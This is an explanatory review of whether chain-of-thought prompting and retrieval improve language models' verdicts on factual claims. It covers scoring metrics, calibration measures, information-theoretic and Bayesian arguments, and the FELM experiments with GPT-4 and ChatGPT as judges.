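# Whether chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval improve language models' judgments of factual claims

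## How a model judges a factual claim and how its judgments are scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People also use them to check statements. A fact-checking tool may use a model to check a politician's figure. A developer may have a chatbot check its own draft before the user sees it, or have one model grade thousands of another model's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. In each case the model acts as a judge. It receives a claim, which is a single true or false statement that someone could check on its own, and returns a verdict.

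Two common aids are chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out reasoning steps before its verdict, and retrieval, which finds documents relevant to the claim and adds them to the model's input. Both add time and expense. Whether they improve the verdicts depends partly on what the model has to decide and, more than one might expect, on which score the researchers report.

### One claim, four set-ups

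*FELM* (2023), by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, is a test set of factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. A worked example in its prompts uses the claim "There were 440 operating nuclear power reactors in the world." The original sentence also gave the reactors' total capacity, so it contained two claims, and a judge could find one right and the other wrong. The example marks the figure of 440 as an error because a reference text dated May 2023 puts the number of operable reactors at 410.

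In the simplest set-up, called closed-book judging, the model sees only the claim and answers "true" or "false". It relies on what it learned in training, which can be out of date because the number of reactors changes from year to year. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example, in which ChatGPT was asked when Russia attacked Kyiv and replied that as of September 2021 no attack had taken place.

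With chain-of-thought prompting, the model first writes something like "only 410 reactors are operable, not 440" and then answers "false". The figure of 410 still has to come from its training, and a model that recalls 440 will reach the wrong verdict. But the recalled figure is now in the text, where the model can compare it with the claim.

With retrieval but no reasoning, the judge gets the passage with the figure 410 and answers directly. It still has to pick out the right number, treat "operable" and "operating" as the same thing, and notice the date. Models can fail at this kind of reading. In an example from Wang and colleagues' survey, a model received a page about the wife of Gerard III, Count of Guelders, and gave her name when asked about Gerard I.

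The fourth set-up uses both aids. In a prompt printed in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), the judge receives a statement and a document, summarises the document's main points, reasons step by step, restates the statement and then chooses between "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". A study needs all four set-ups to separate the effects of the two aids, because comparing a plain verdict only with the combined version doesn't show which aid made the difference.

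The source of the documents also matters. Some experiments give the judge gold evidence, the passage that human annotators used to decide the claim's label. Others make the system search a fixed collection, or use live search, where the model or its provider queries the open web at the moment of judging. A wrong verdict after a search can mean that the search failed or that the judge misread a good result. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separated these causes by following each piece of evidence from the collection to the verdict. Where the evidence was easy to find, the search retrieved all of it for 226 of 228 claims, and the judge had the complete evidence in 56 of the 62 errors. In another part of the study, most errors occurred without complete evidence. The evidence was not in the collection for 37 errors, the search missed it for 28, and the judge had all of it for only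 20.

### Truth, support and whose answer it is

Researchers use "judge" for three different tasks. In self-evaluation, a model judges its own answer. In grading, it judges another model's answer, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer (a known correct answer) and sometimes by picking the better of two answers. In document checking, it decides whether a given text supports a claim.

A good score at grading other models' answers is poor evidence of a language model's skill at self-evaluation. Both tasks present a question and an answer, usually with no explicit marker of which tokens the model wrote. But a model's own answer is one it already found plausible enough to write, so its mistakes tend to occur where its knowledge is weakest. A reference answer also changes grading, because the judge can then compare two texts without knowing the subject.

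A document can support a false claim, so checking a claim against a document does not establish whether the claim is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defined the standard for this check, which it calls "attributable to identified sources". If an outdated brochure gives the figure 440 and a claim repeats it, the right answer to "does this document support the claim?" is yes, even if the figure is now wrong.

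*DREAM* (2026), a study of how to evaluate AI-written research reports, tested this with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair contained a correct claim with a supporting citation and a plausible false variant with a citation that matched it equally well. The experimenters replaced a growing share of the correct claims with the false ones. An existing score that compares claims only with their cited pages stayed the same throughout. A score based on fresh searches, made without regard to the citations, fell steadily as the share of false claims rose. The sample is small, but the citation score stayed the same because of how it is designed, so a large sample is not needed to show this.

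The opposite mismatch is also common. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) examined articles about notable people and found that the accessible cited sources did not support about 27% of the claims they annotated in the body of the articles, though many of those claims may well be true.

A judge with documents needs a verdict for claims that the evidence doesn't settle. The judging prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) allows three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. "Refuted" requires a positive statement that contradicts the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850. If the documents don't address the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient". Without this rule, according to the paper, a judge tends to treat missing evidence as refutation, which raises the count of false claims. Researchers can cause the same problem during analysis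 if they count "insufficient" as "false" to get a two-way score. Retrieval would then seem to make a judge reject more claims when it had only returned unhelpful pages.

Some benchmarks now test different factual skills separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has one test for what a model knows without help, one for how well it uses search, one for how faithfully it sticks to a supplied document, and one for images. Its overall score, though, is the average of the four.

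### Getting a judgment out of a model

The simplest method is to read the word the model gives as its verdict. This works with any model, but it doesn't show how close the model was to giving a different verdict.

To measure P(True), a researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads off the probability the model assigns to the "True" option as its next token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced the measure. It requires access to token probabilities, which providers of commercial models don't always give. After chain-of-thought prompting, P(True) also depends on the reasoning the model has just written. If that reasoning ends with "so the claim is false", the next token is almost certain to be the "False" option. A P(True) of 0.02 at that point may reflect the last sentence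 of the reasoning more than the model's knowledge.

Stated confidence avoids the access problem because the model writes a number such as "85%". *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of asking for this number. One prompt asks for an answer and a confidence together, and another asks for step-by-step analysis first. In a third method, called self-probing, the model answers in one chat, then rates that answer in a separate chat with no memory of the first.

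The remaining method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and count. If $\tilde{Y}$ is the verdict under test and $\hat{Y}_1, \dots, \hat{Y}_M$ are the repeated samples, the agreement score is

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

If seven of ten samples answer "false", the verdict "false" gets a confidence of 0.7. Because each sample can contain its own chain of reasoning, agreement reflects variation between chains that P(True) at the end of a single chain would miss. But agreement measures how stable the verdict is, and a model that has firmly learned a wrong figure will give the same verdict every time. Xiong and colleagues also combined agreement with stated confidence by weighting each vote by its stated confidence. If two samples answer "false" with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and a third answers "true" with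 0.6, the confidence in "false" is 1.7 divided by 2.3, or 0.74.

Counting samples is easy when they are verdicts but harder when they are free-form answers, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" should count as the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes techniques that group samples by meaning first.

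Chain-of-thought prompting is an instruction that any model can receive, whereas a reasoning model has been trained to produce a long reasoning text before it answers, often with a switch or an effort setting. This difference affects how to interpret almost any experiment on reasoning. Telling an ordinary model to answer at once removes the written reasoning, but the same instruction may only shorten a reasoning model's visible reply, while the model still produces the long reasoning text first. For a reasoning model, the clean comparison is between settings of the switch. A finding that "think step by step" adds nothing may only mean that the model was already reasoning that way. Results from prompting older models don't automatically apply to reasoning models, because the training changed the model itself.

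### Scoring the verdicts

For a judge that looks for errors, it is convenient to treat a false claim as the "positive" case. A true positive (TP) is a false claim that the judge flags, and a false positive (FP) is a true claim that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a false claim that it accepts, and a true negative (TN) is a true claim that it accepts. All the usual scores combine the counts of these four outcomes.

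Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are false. Judge A is cautious and flags 50 claims as false, 40 of them correctly. Judge B flags 220, 120 of them correctly.

| Score | Formula | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all claims | 83% | 82% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| False-pass rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 80% | 40% |
| F1 on errors | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.32 | 0.57 |
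| Macro-F1 | mean of F1 on false claims and F1 on true claims | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of accuracy on false claims and accuracy on true claims | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the judge flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either one is low. The false-pass rate is the share of false claims that the judge does not flag.

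Suppose Judges A and B are the same model, without and with retrieval. A paper that reports accuracy will conclude that retrieval did slight harm, while one that reports F1 on errors or balanced accuracy will conclude that it helped a great deal. Both would be reporting the same 1,000 verdicts correctly. Judge B caught 80 more false claims but wrongly flagged 90 more true ones, and because accuracy counts every mistake equally, the gain disappears. A judge that accepted every claim would have an accuracy of 80%, only three points below Judge A.

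F1 also has weaknesses. It ignores true negatives, so a judge that flags all 1,000 claims gets an F1 of 0.33, slightly higher than Judge A's. The score also depends on which class the researchers call positive, so an F1 means little unless the paper names that class. If researchers compute F1 on true claims instead, Judge A scores higher, 0.90 to 0.89.

Such reversals happen in real data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 judged ChatGPT's writing and recommendation answers claim by claim. Asking it to reason first raised its F1 on errors from 7.3 to 13.9 (out of 100) but lowered its balanced accuracy on the same passages from 48.1 to 42.4, where guessing gives 50. With reasoning, GPT-4 caught 20.6% of the errors instead of 5.5%, but the published figures imply that its accuracy on correct passages dropped from about 91% to about 64%. Flagging every passage would have scored an F1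 of about 29, higher than either result, so the gain in F1 is hard to call a success for reasoning.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) that balanced accuracy should be the standard score for judges. Their reason comes from what people do with judges, which is mostly to compare how often different models go wrong. If a share $x$ of a model's answers is wrong, the judge will report a share

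$$y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$$

where TPR is the judge's recall and FPR is the share of correct answers that it flags. A real difference $\Delta x$ between two models therefore shows up as $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\Delta x$, and the factor in brackets is just balanced accuracy on another scale (twice balanced accuracy, minus one). If one model makes ten percentage points more errors than another, Judge A will show a gap of about two points and Judge B a gap of almost five. In 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best 75% of the time, against 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

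The argument assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next, which is false if the judge is more likely to accept answers that resemble its own. Judges also have uses other than comparing models, such as flagging claims for an editor to check. The share of claims that are false does not change balanced accuracy, but it does change how many flags are correct. If only 10 claims in 1,000 were false, Judge B would catch 6 of them and wrongly flag about 124 true claims, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. An editor who has to follow up every flag might reasonably prefer Judge A. Balanced accuracy is the best single number for testing whether an aid helps, but recall and the false-alarm rate should be reported with it.

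In *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), Rahman, Islam and colleagues reviewed 64 studies and found that accuracy, precision, recall and F1 were widely used, with scores averaged across classes when there were three labels. They warn that these scores can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Comparisons between two answers largely avoid this problem because neither position is much less likely to hold the correct answer, so plain accuracy is fine for them.

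### Scoring the confidence

A model that gives a probability can be useful even when its verdicts are no better, provided that its confidence in a verdict is low when that verdict is wrong. P(True) is the probability the model gives that a claim is true, so a P(True) of 0.1 means a confidence of 0.9 in the verdict "false".

Calibration is the match between confidence and results: among all verdicts given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin $m$ by the number of verdicts $n_m$ in it:

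$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

A score of zero is perfect. The score depends on how the researchers choose the bins, and Lin and colleagues cite work in which that choice changed the ranking of methods.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $Y_i$, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

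$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(c_i - Y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a judge that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some papers instead use AUROC to measure whether true claims get a higher P(True) than false ones, and the two versions are not interchangeable.

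These scores can disagree even more sharply than those for verdicts. For example, two judges might each be right 80% of the time. The first gives every verdict a confidence of 0.8. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same whether the verdict is right or wrong. The second gives a confidence of 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.90 whenever it is wrong. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.17 if a single bin covers 0.90 to 1.00 and 0.19 if the two values fall in separate bins. Both judges have a Brier score of 0.16.

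An aid could turn either judge into the other by changing only its confidence, without changing any verdicts. Training can also target confidence alone. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a method that rewards well-placed confidence only after the model has finished its reasoning, and reports that most of the remaining errors became low-confidence ones with no loss of accuracy. Calibration matters to someone who wants to know how far to trust the verdicts overall, while ranking matters to someone who can send a fifth of the claims to a human checker. The overconfident judge is ideal for the second use because all its errors are among the verdicts with confidence below 0.95, which go to the human.

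## Theoretical reasons to expect help from reasoning and from sources

Retrieval can give a language model information it lacks, such as this year's count of nuclear reactors. A model that never learned the figure and has no sources can reach it only by luck, however long it reasons. This suggests that retrieval should help factual judgments much more than chain-of-thought prompting does. The argument is sound, but it covers only whether a model has the information, and models often fail to use information they have.

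### Information held and information used

Information theory makes the argument exact. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the average amount, in bits, by which learning $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. Let $Y$ be whether the claim is true, $K$ everything the judge starts with (the claim and the trained model), and $R$ the reasoning text. The model produces $R$ from $K$ and some random numbers, so a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

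$$I(Y;R) \le I(Y;K)$$

Adding $R$ to $K$ doesn't raise the total either. A retrieved document $D$ is different because it comes from outside:

$$I(Y;K,D) = I(Y;K) + I(Y;D \mid K)$$

The last term measures what the document adds for a judge that already has $K$. It can be large for last week's news and close to zero for an encyclopedia page that the model has already learned. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, concludes that "no amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

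But the inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an opponent's encrypted messages, which contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but only someone who can decrypt them can use it. The theory therefore measures information relative to the predictions that an observer with limited computing power can make, and by that measure decryption can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, notes that this doesn't violate the inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a newer measure of what such observers can learn from data.

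Language models are limited observers in this sense. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Both models received the full word, but as tokens rather than letters, and spelling it out made the letters available for counting.

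Stored facts can be similarly hard to reach. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimate that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts tested but could not reliably recall 25–33% without reasoning. Reasoning can bring up related facts that lead to the one needed, although Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong answer more likely. Models don't necessarily use reasoning well for recall by default, but *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that training can improve this.

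Reasoning can also break a claim into parts. To judge "A was born before B", a model must recall two dates and compare them, and it may know both dates without being able to compare them in a single step. In controlled experiments with invented biographies, *Physics of Language Models* (2023) found that models retrieved stored facts very well but struggled with even simple comparisons unless they wrote out intermediate steps in both training and use. Whatever the prompt, they almost completely failed to identify a person from an attribute. These results are old, but they distinguish recalling a fact from reasoning with it, which a single accuracy score would not. Splitting a claim also adds chances for error. If a verdict depends on four steps and each is independently right 95% of the time, all four are right only 81% of the time.

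### How far evidence should move a verdict

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a judge's confidence. Suppose the judge starts with a probability of 0.6 that a claim is true, called the prior. It then searches, and the search finds a supporting source for 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If it finds support, the new probability, or posterior, is

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{support}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.54}{0.62} \approx 0.87$$

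The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5.

Now suppose the judge copies the claim into the search box. A search for "440 operating nuclear reactors" is more likely to return pages containing the number 440, including outdated ones. If such a search finds support for 60% of false claims, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 and the posterior to 0.69. The supporting page may look the same in both cases, but it is weaker evidence here because the judge could more easily have found such a page for a false claim.

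A model can also write a rationale to support the verdict it already favours. Such a rationale is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The table compares the three kinds of evidence. The last column assumes that the judge answers "true" whenever the posterior is above 0.5.

| Evidence | Supports true claims | Supports false claims | Likelihood ratio | Posterior with support | Posterior without support | Accuracy |
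|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source from a neutral search | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 86% |
| Source from a search worded like the claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 70% |
| Rationale written from the prior belief | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60% |

Without any evidence, the judge would answer "true" every time and be right 60% of the time, so the rationale does not improve its accuracy. If the judge treats a favourable rationale like a source from a neutral search, it will report a confidence of 0.87 for claims that are true 60% of the time, which is 27 points too high. Sources that copy one another can also make the judge overconfident. Two independent sources of the better kind would justify a posterior of 0.97, but a page and its exact copy justify only 0.87.

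Not every rationale is empty. If the reasoning recalls a relevant fact that the quick judgment missed, that fact can have a high likelihood ratio, and the judge should move. The theory can't settle how often this happens, but it does suggest a test. A judge that updates correctly can't predict the direction of its own next update, because if it expected to become more confident, it should already be more confident. In symbols, with $b$ for the initial belief and $\Delta b$ for the change,

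$$E[\Delta b \mid b] = 0$$

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They had a separate model rate the belief expressed at the start and end of each piece of reasoning, then fitted a straight line that used the starting belief to predict the change. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further, or fall less, than low ones. For example, if the slope is 0.2 and beliefs of 0.5 stay the same on average, then beliefs of 0.9 rise to 0.98 on average and beliefs of 0.1 fall to 0.02. Positive slopes were widespread across models, including with chain-of-thought prompting.

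A positive slope could be harmless if the first belief was not extreme enough, since making it more extreme would then correct it. But where true outcomes were available, steeper slopes were associated with worse Brier scores, which makes that explanation less likely. The tasks were forecasting, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers, so it is unclear how strongly the pattern applies to settled facts.

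### The link between generating errors and classifying statements

Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) relies on a model's ability to recognise wrong answers that it generated itself. Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proved a relation between generating errors and recognising them, though the result is easy to overinterpret. They divide plausible statements into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors. The generation error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that the model generates a statement from $\mathcal{E}$.

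The classification test, called Is-It-Valid, is half valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half errors drawn uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$. Nobody asks the model for a verdict. The classifier counts a statement as valid if the model would write it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong, then

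$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at that threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to statements the classifier accepts and the total that the training distribution assigns to them. The theorem assumes a finite set of plausible statements and training data with no errors. A version with prompts replaces the fraction with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

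The factor of 2 comes from the false statements that the classifier wrongly accepts. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates each wrongly accepted one with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice as much. The classifier's other mistakes are valid statements below the threshold, to which the model gives a combined probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. A calibrated model must put about as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does, so the rest of that probability must fall on errors.

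For a birthday question there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is about 0.005. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 20% of the test items, it must be wrong at least 39% of the time when it generates answers. For facts with no pattern to learn, the paper also derives a bound from the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that data, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound extends an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or "I don't know".

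The bound limits the classification error to roughly half the generation error, but this doesn't imply that a model can catch many of its own errors. Consider a model that, for every person, puts a probability of 0.5 on the right birthday and 0.5 on one particular wrong date, with no option to abstain. Half its answers are wrong. The classifier accepts every correct date and only one of the 364 wrong dates per person, so its error rate on the test is about 0.14%. But the wrong date it accepts is the only one the model ever writes, so its false-pass rate on the model's own answers is 100%.

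So the bound doesn't establish how well a model judges its own mistakes or answers when asked for a verdict. It is also nearly uninformative for a true/false question, where the fraction equals 1 because there is one valid answer and one error. A separate theorem covers that case, but without the factor of 2.

Later training weakens the link further. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, states that models trained to avoid false answers should be poorly calibrated in this sense, which makes $\delta$ large and the bound weak. A model can also avoid errors by abstaining. According to the 2025 paper, neither search nor reasoning is a complete fix, because scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing after a failed search. A judge has the same incentive to guess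 if it gets no credit for "insufficient evidence".

### Why checking is sometimes easier than answering

Many people expect self-evaluation to work because checking an answer seems easier than finding one. In mathematics, checking is often easier. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The check requires only the product given in the question, which can be compared with the result of multiplying the pair. Similarly, anyone can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it, without knowing how to solve the equation.

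A date can't be checked by calculation. Nothing in "she was born on 14 March" shows whether the day is right, so the judge has to know the date or look it up. Not all mathematics is easy to check either. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei also points out that an answer key can make checking trivial, and a reliable source does the same for a date.

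In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this difference on models that are now old. Each model wrote many answers, judged them, and kept those it rated well. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed that by less than half a percentage point. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to about 26% but barely helped the smaller versions. The models reasoned before judging the puzzles but gave direct verdicts in the main trivia results, so the type of task wasn't the only difference between the two tests. The smaller models' results also show that an easy check doesn't help a model that can't carry it out.

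Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. With too little training they could do neither, and with enough they could usually do both. Large commercial models can also recognise some facts they can't produce. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Higher reasoning effort did not close this gap. When new training replaced one invented answer with another, the open models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct, which suggests that models may misjudge outdated claims.

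The two studies differ in whose errors the model has to catch, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Partial knowledge helps a model check an answer only if that knowledge didn't already go into the answer. Suppose a model knows only that someone was born in autumn. It can reject about three quarters of randomly chosen wrong dates, so it will look like a decent judge of other people's claims. But its own guess will already be an autumn date, with a 1 in 91 chance of being right, and knowing the season won't help it tell whether that guess is wrong.

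### Predictions

The arguments lead to several predictions, any of which could turn out to be wrong:

- Gold evidence should help most with recent or obscure facts, where closed-book judgments are close to chance. It should help little with facts that the model already recalls easily.
- Reasoning should help with claims that need arithmetic, a comparison or a fact that is stored but hard to recall. For an unpredictable event after the end of the training data, reasoning alone might make a judge say "false" more often, but it shouldn't raise balanced accuracy.
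- Once the judge has a sentence that plainly settles the claim, reasoning should add little. There is more for it to do when the judge has to combine passages or reconcile dates.
- Searching for "number of operable reactors" should produce a lower false-pass rate than searching for the claimed number.
- If rationales mostly repeat the initial belief, chain-of-thought prompting should raise confidence more than accuracy and worsen calibration.
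- A judge should accept more of its own false answers than randomly altered ones. A reliable document should narrow that difference, since the judge no longer depends on the knowledge that produced the mistake.

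## Experiments that compare both aids on the same claims

If one study tests reasoning on one set of claims and another tests retrieval on a different set, the results are hard to compare, because one set may depend more on obscure facts. A few experiments avoid this problem by testing both aids with the same models on the same claims. The two described in most detail here date from 2023 and used models that are now outdated. A 2026 study repeats the comparison with models that let users switch reasoning on and off.

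### GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges of ChatGPT's answers

Chen and colleagues built FELM from 847 answers that ChatGPT wrote in five domains: world knowledge, science and technology, writing and recommendation, reasoning (mostly school-level word problems) and mathematics (mostly harder problems). They cut the answers into 4,425 segments, most of them single sentences. Two experts labelled every answer, and a reviewer helped settle disagreements. They found errors in 785 segments, or about 18%. ChatGPT made these errors without being told to, so FELM is more realistic than tests with planted errors. The experts agreed on 91% of segments overall but only 81.5% in world knowledge, so some labels there are debatable.

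The main judges were the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Each judge saw a question and all the segments of an answer, then listed the numbers of the segments with errors. There were four conditions:

- In the plain condition, the judge gave only its list.
- In the chain-of-thought condition, it explained the errors before giving the list.
- In the link condition, it also saw the web addresses of the pages the experts had consulted, but not the pages themselves.
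- In the document condition, it saw text from those pages. A program cut each page into chunks of 512 tokens and picked the most relevant one with BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

The table gives F1 on errors, out of 100, counted by segment. The reasoning and mathematics domains had no references.

| Judge and domain | Plain | Chain of thought | Links | Documents |
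|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, world knowledge | 40.2 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4, science and technology | 19.7 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4, writing and recommendation | 22.3 | 26.2 | 46.5 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4, reasoning problems | 51.9 | 63.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 38.1 | 38.4 | – | – |
| GPT-4, all five domains | 35.4 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 48.3 |
| ChatGPT, all five domains | 4.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 15.7 |

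Without aids, GPT-4 scored only slightly above the F1 of about 30 that a judge would get by flagging every segment. Both aids helped, documents more than reasoning. The gains were not limited to F1, since balanced accuracy also rose from 60.7 to 63.7 with reasoning and to 67.1 with documents.

GPT-4's gain from documents came from recall. It caught 39.2% of the errors with documents and 24.4% without them, while its precision hardly changed (62.9% with, 64.0% without). So without documents GPT-4 mostly failed by accepting false segments, as one would expect of a judge that lacks the relevant facts. Although overall precision was steady, false alarms rose in one domain. The published figures imply that in writing and recommendation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 67 correct segments with documents and about 4 without them. It also caught about 118 errors there instead of 34, so most users would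 probably accept the extra false alarms.

The gains from reasoning fit the theory less closely. Reasoning should help most where the judge has to calculate, and F1 rose by 12 points on the word problems, but it rose by only 0.3 on the harder mathematics. On world knowledge it rose by 10 points, almost as much as on the word problems and three quarters of the gain from documents in that category. Perhaps writing an explanation led GPT-4 to recall stored facts that it did not use in a quick verdict, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

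GPT-4's gain from reasoning also depended on how the researchers divided the text. In a second version of each condition, a model first split the segments into separate claims, and a segment counted as wrong if the judge flagged any of its claims. GPT-4's overall F1 was then 33.1 without aids, 31.7 with reasoning and 46.0 with documents. On world knowledge, reasoning still raised F1 from 39.2 to 52.9, slightly above the 50.4 with documents. It hurt performance in science and caused many false alarms in writing and recommendation. Documents improved the overall score under both divisions, so their benefit is more dependable than that of reasoning.

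ChatGPT caught 2.9% of the errors without aids and 2.0% with chain-of-thought prompting. With retrieved documents, it caught 10.1%, or 20.3% when it judged separate claims. Chen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have missed so many errors partly because it wrote the answers itself. But it was also the weaker model, and FELM has no answers by other models that could help separate the two explanations.

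Documents barely helped the third judge, the open model Vicuna-33B. Without aids, it caught 73% of the errors, but only because it flagged most segments. Its precision was 18%, the same as the share of segments with errors, so its flags were no better than random. Documents raised its F1 from 28.9 to 29.4 and left its balanced accuracy at 50.6.

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve ChatGPT's reasoning by sampling nine responses and taking a majority vote. This raised the F1 of chain-of-thought prompting above that of the plain condition. F1 for segments rose from 3.8 to 7.0, compared with 4.9 for the plain condition. F1 for whole answers, which counted as wrong if any segment was wrong, rose from 11.0 to 23.1, compared with 15.6 for the plain condition.

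Voting helped less than it seems to. It made ChatGPT flag about four times as many answers, but only 29.4% of the flagged answers contained an error. Since 33.3% of all answers contained one, picking answers at random would have been more precise. Calculated from the published figures, balanced accuracy was about 48 for whole answers, slightly below chance, and about 51 for segments. The study also didn't test the plain condition with voting, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of sampling nine times.

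### Ideal references and very short reasoning

FELM gave retrieval nearly ideal conditions, because experts had already found the right pages and the program only had to choose a passage from them. A real system would have to find those pages first. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tested this extra step with a small open model and 293 claims. When the system searched full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower than with small stores built from the annotators' evidence. Part of that drop may have come from the form of the evidence, because for some claims the full collections held archived web pages instead of the annotators' concise answers. The drop is still much larger than the 6.4 points of balanced accuracy that GPT-4 gained from FELM's documents.

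In writing and recommendation, seeing only the addresses of the pages the experts had chosen raised GPT-4's F1 from 22.3 to 46.5, most of the way to the 52.2 it reached with page text. One of the errors helps explain why. A user had asked for online courses, and ChatGPT recommended *Python Crash Course* by Eric Matthes, which is a book. The experts had linked to an Amazon page with the title in its address, so a judge could get a strong hint without reading the page.

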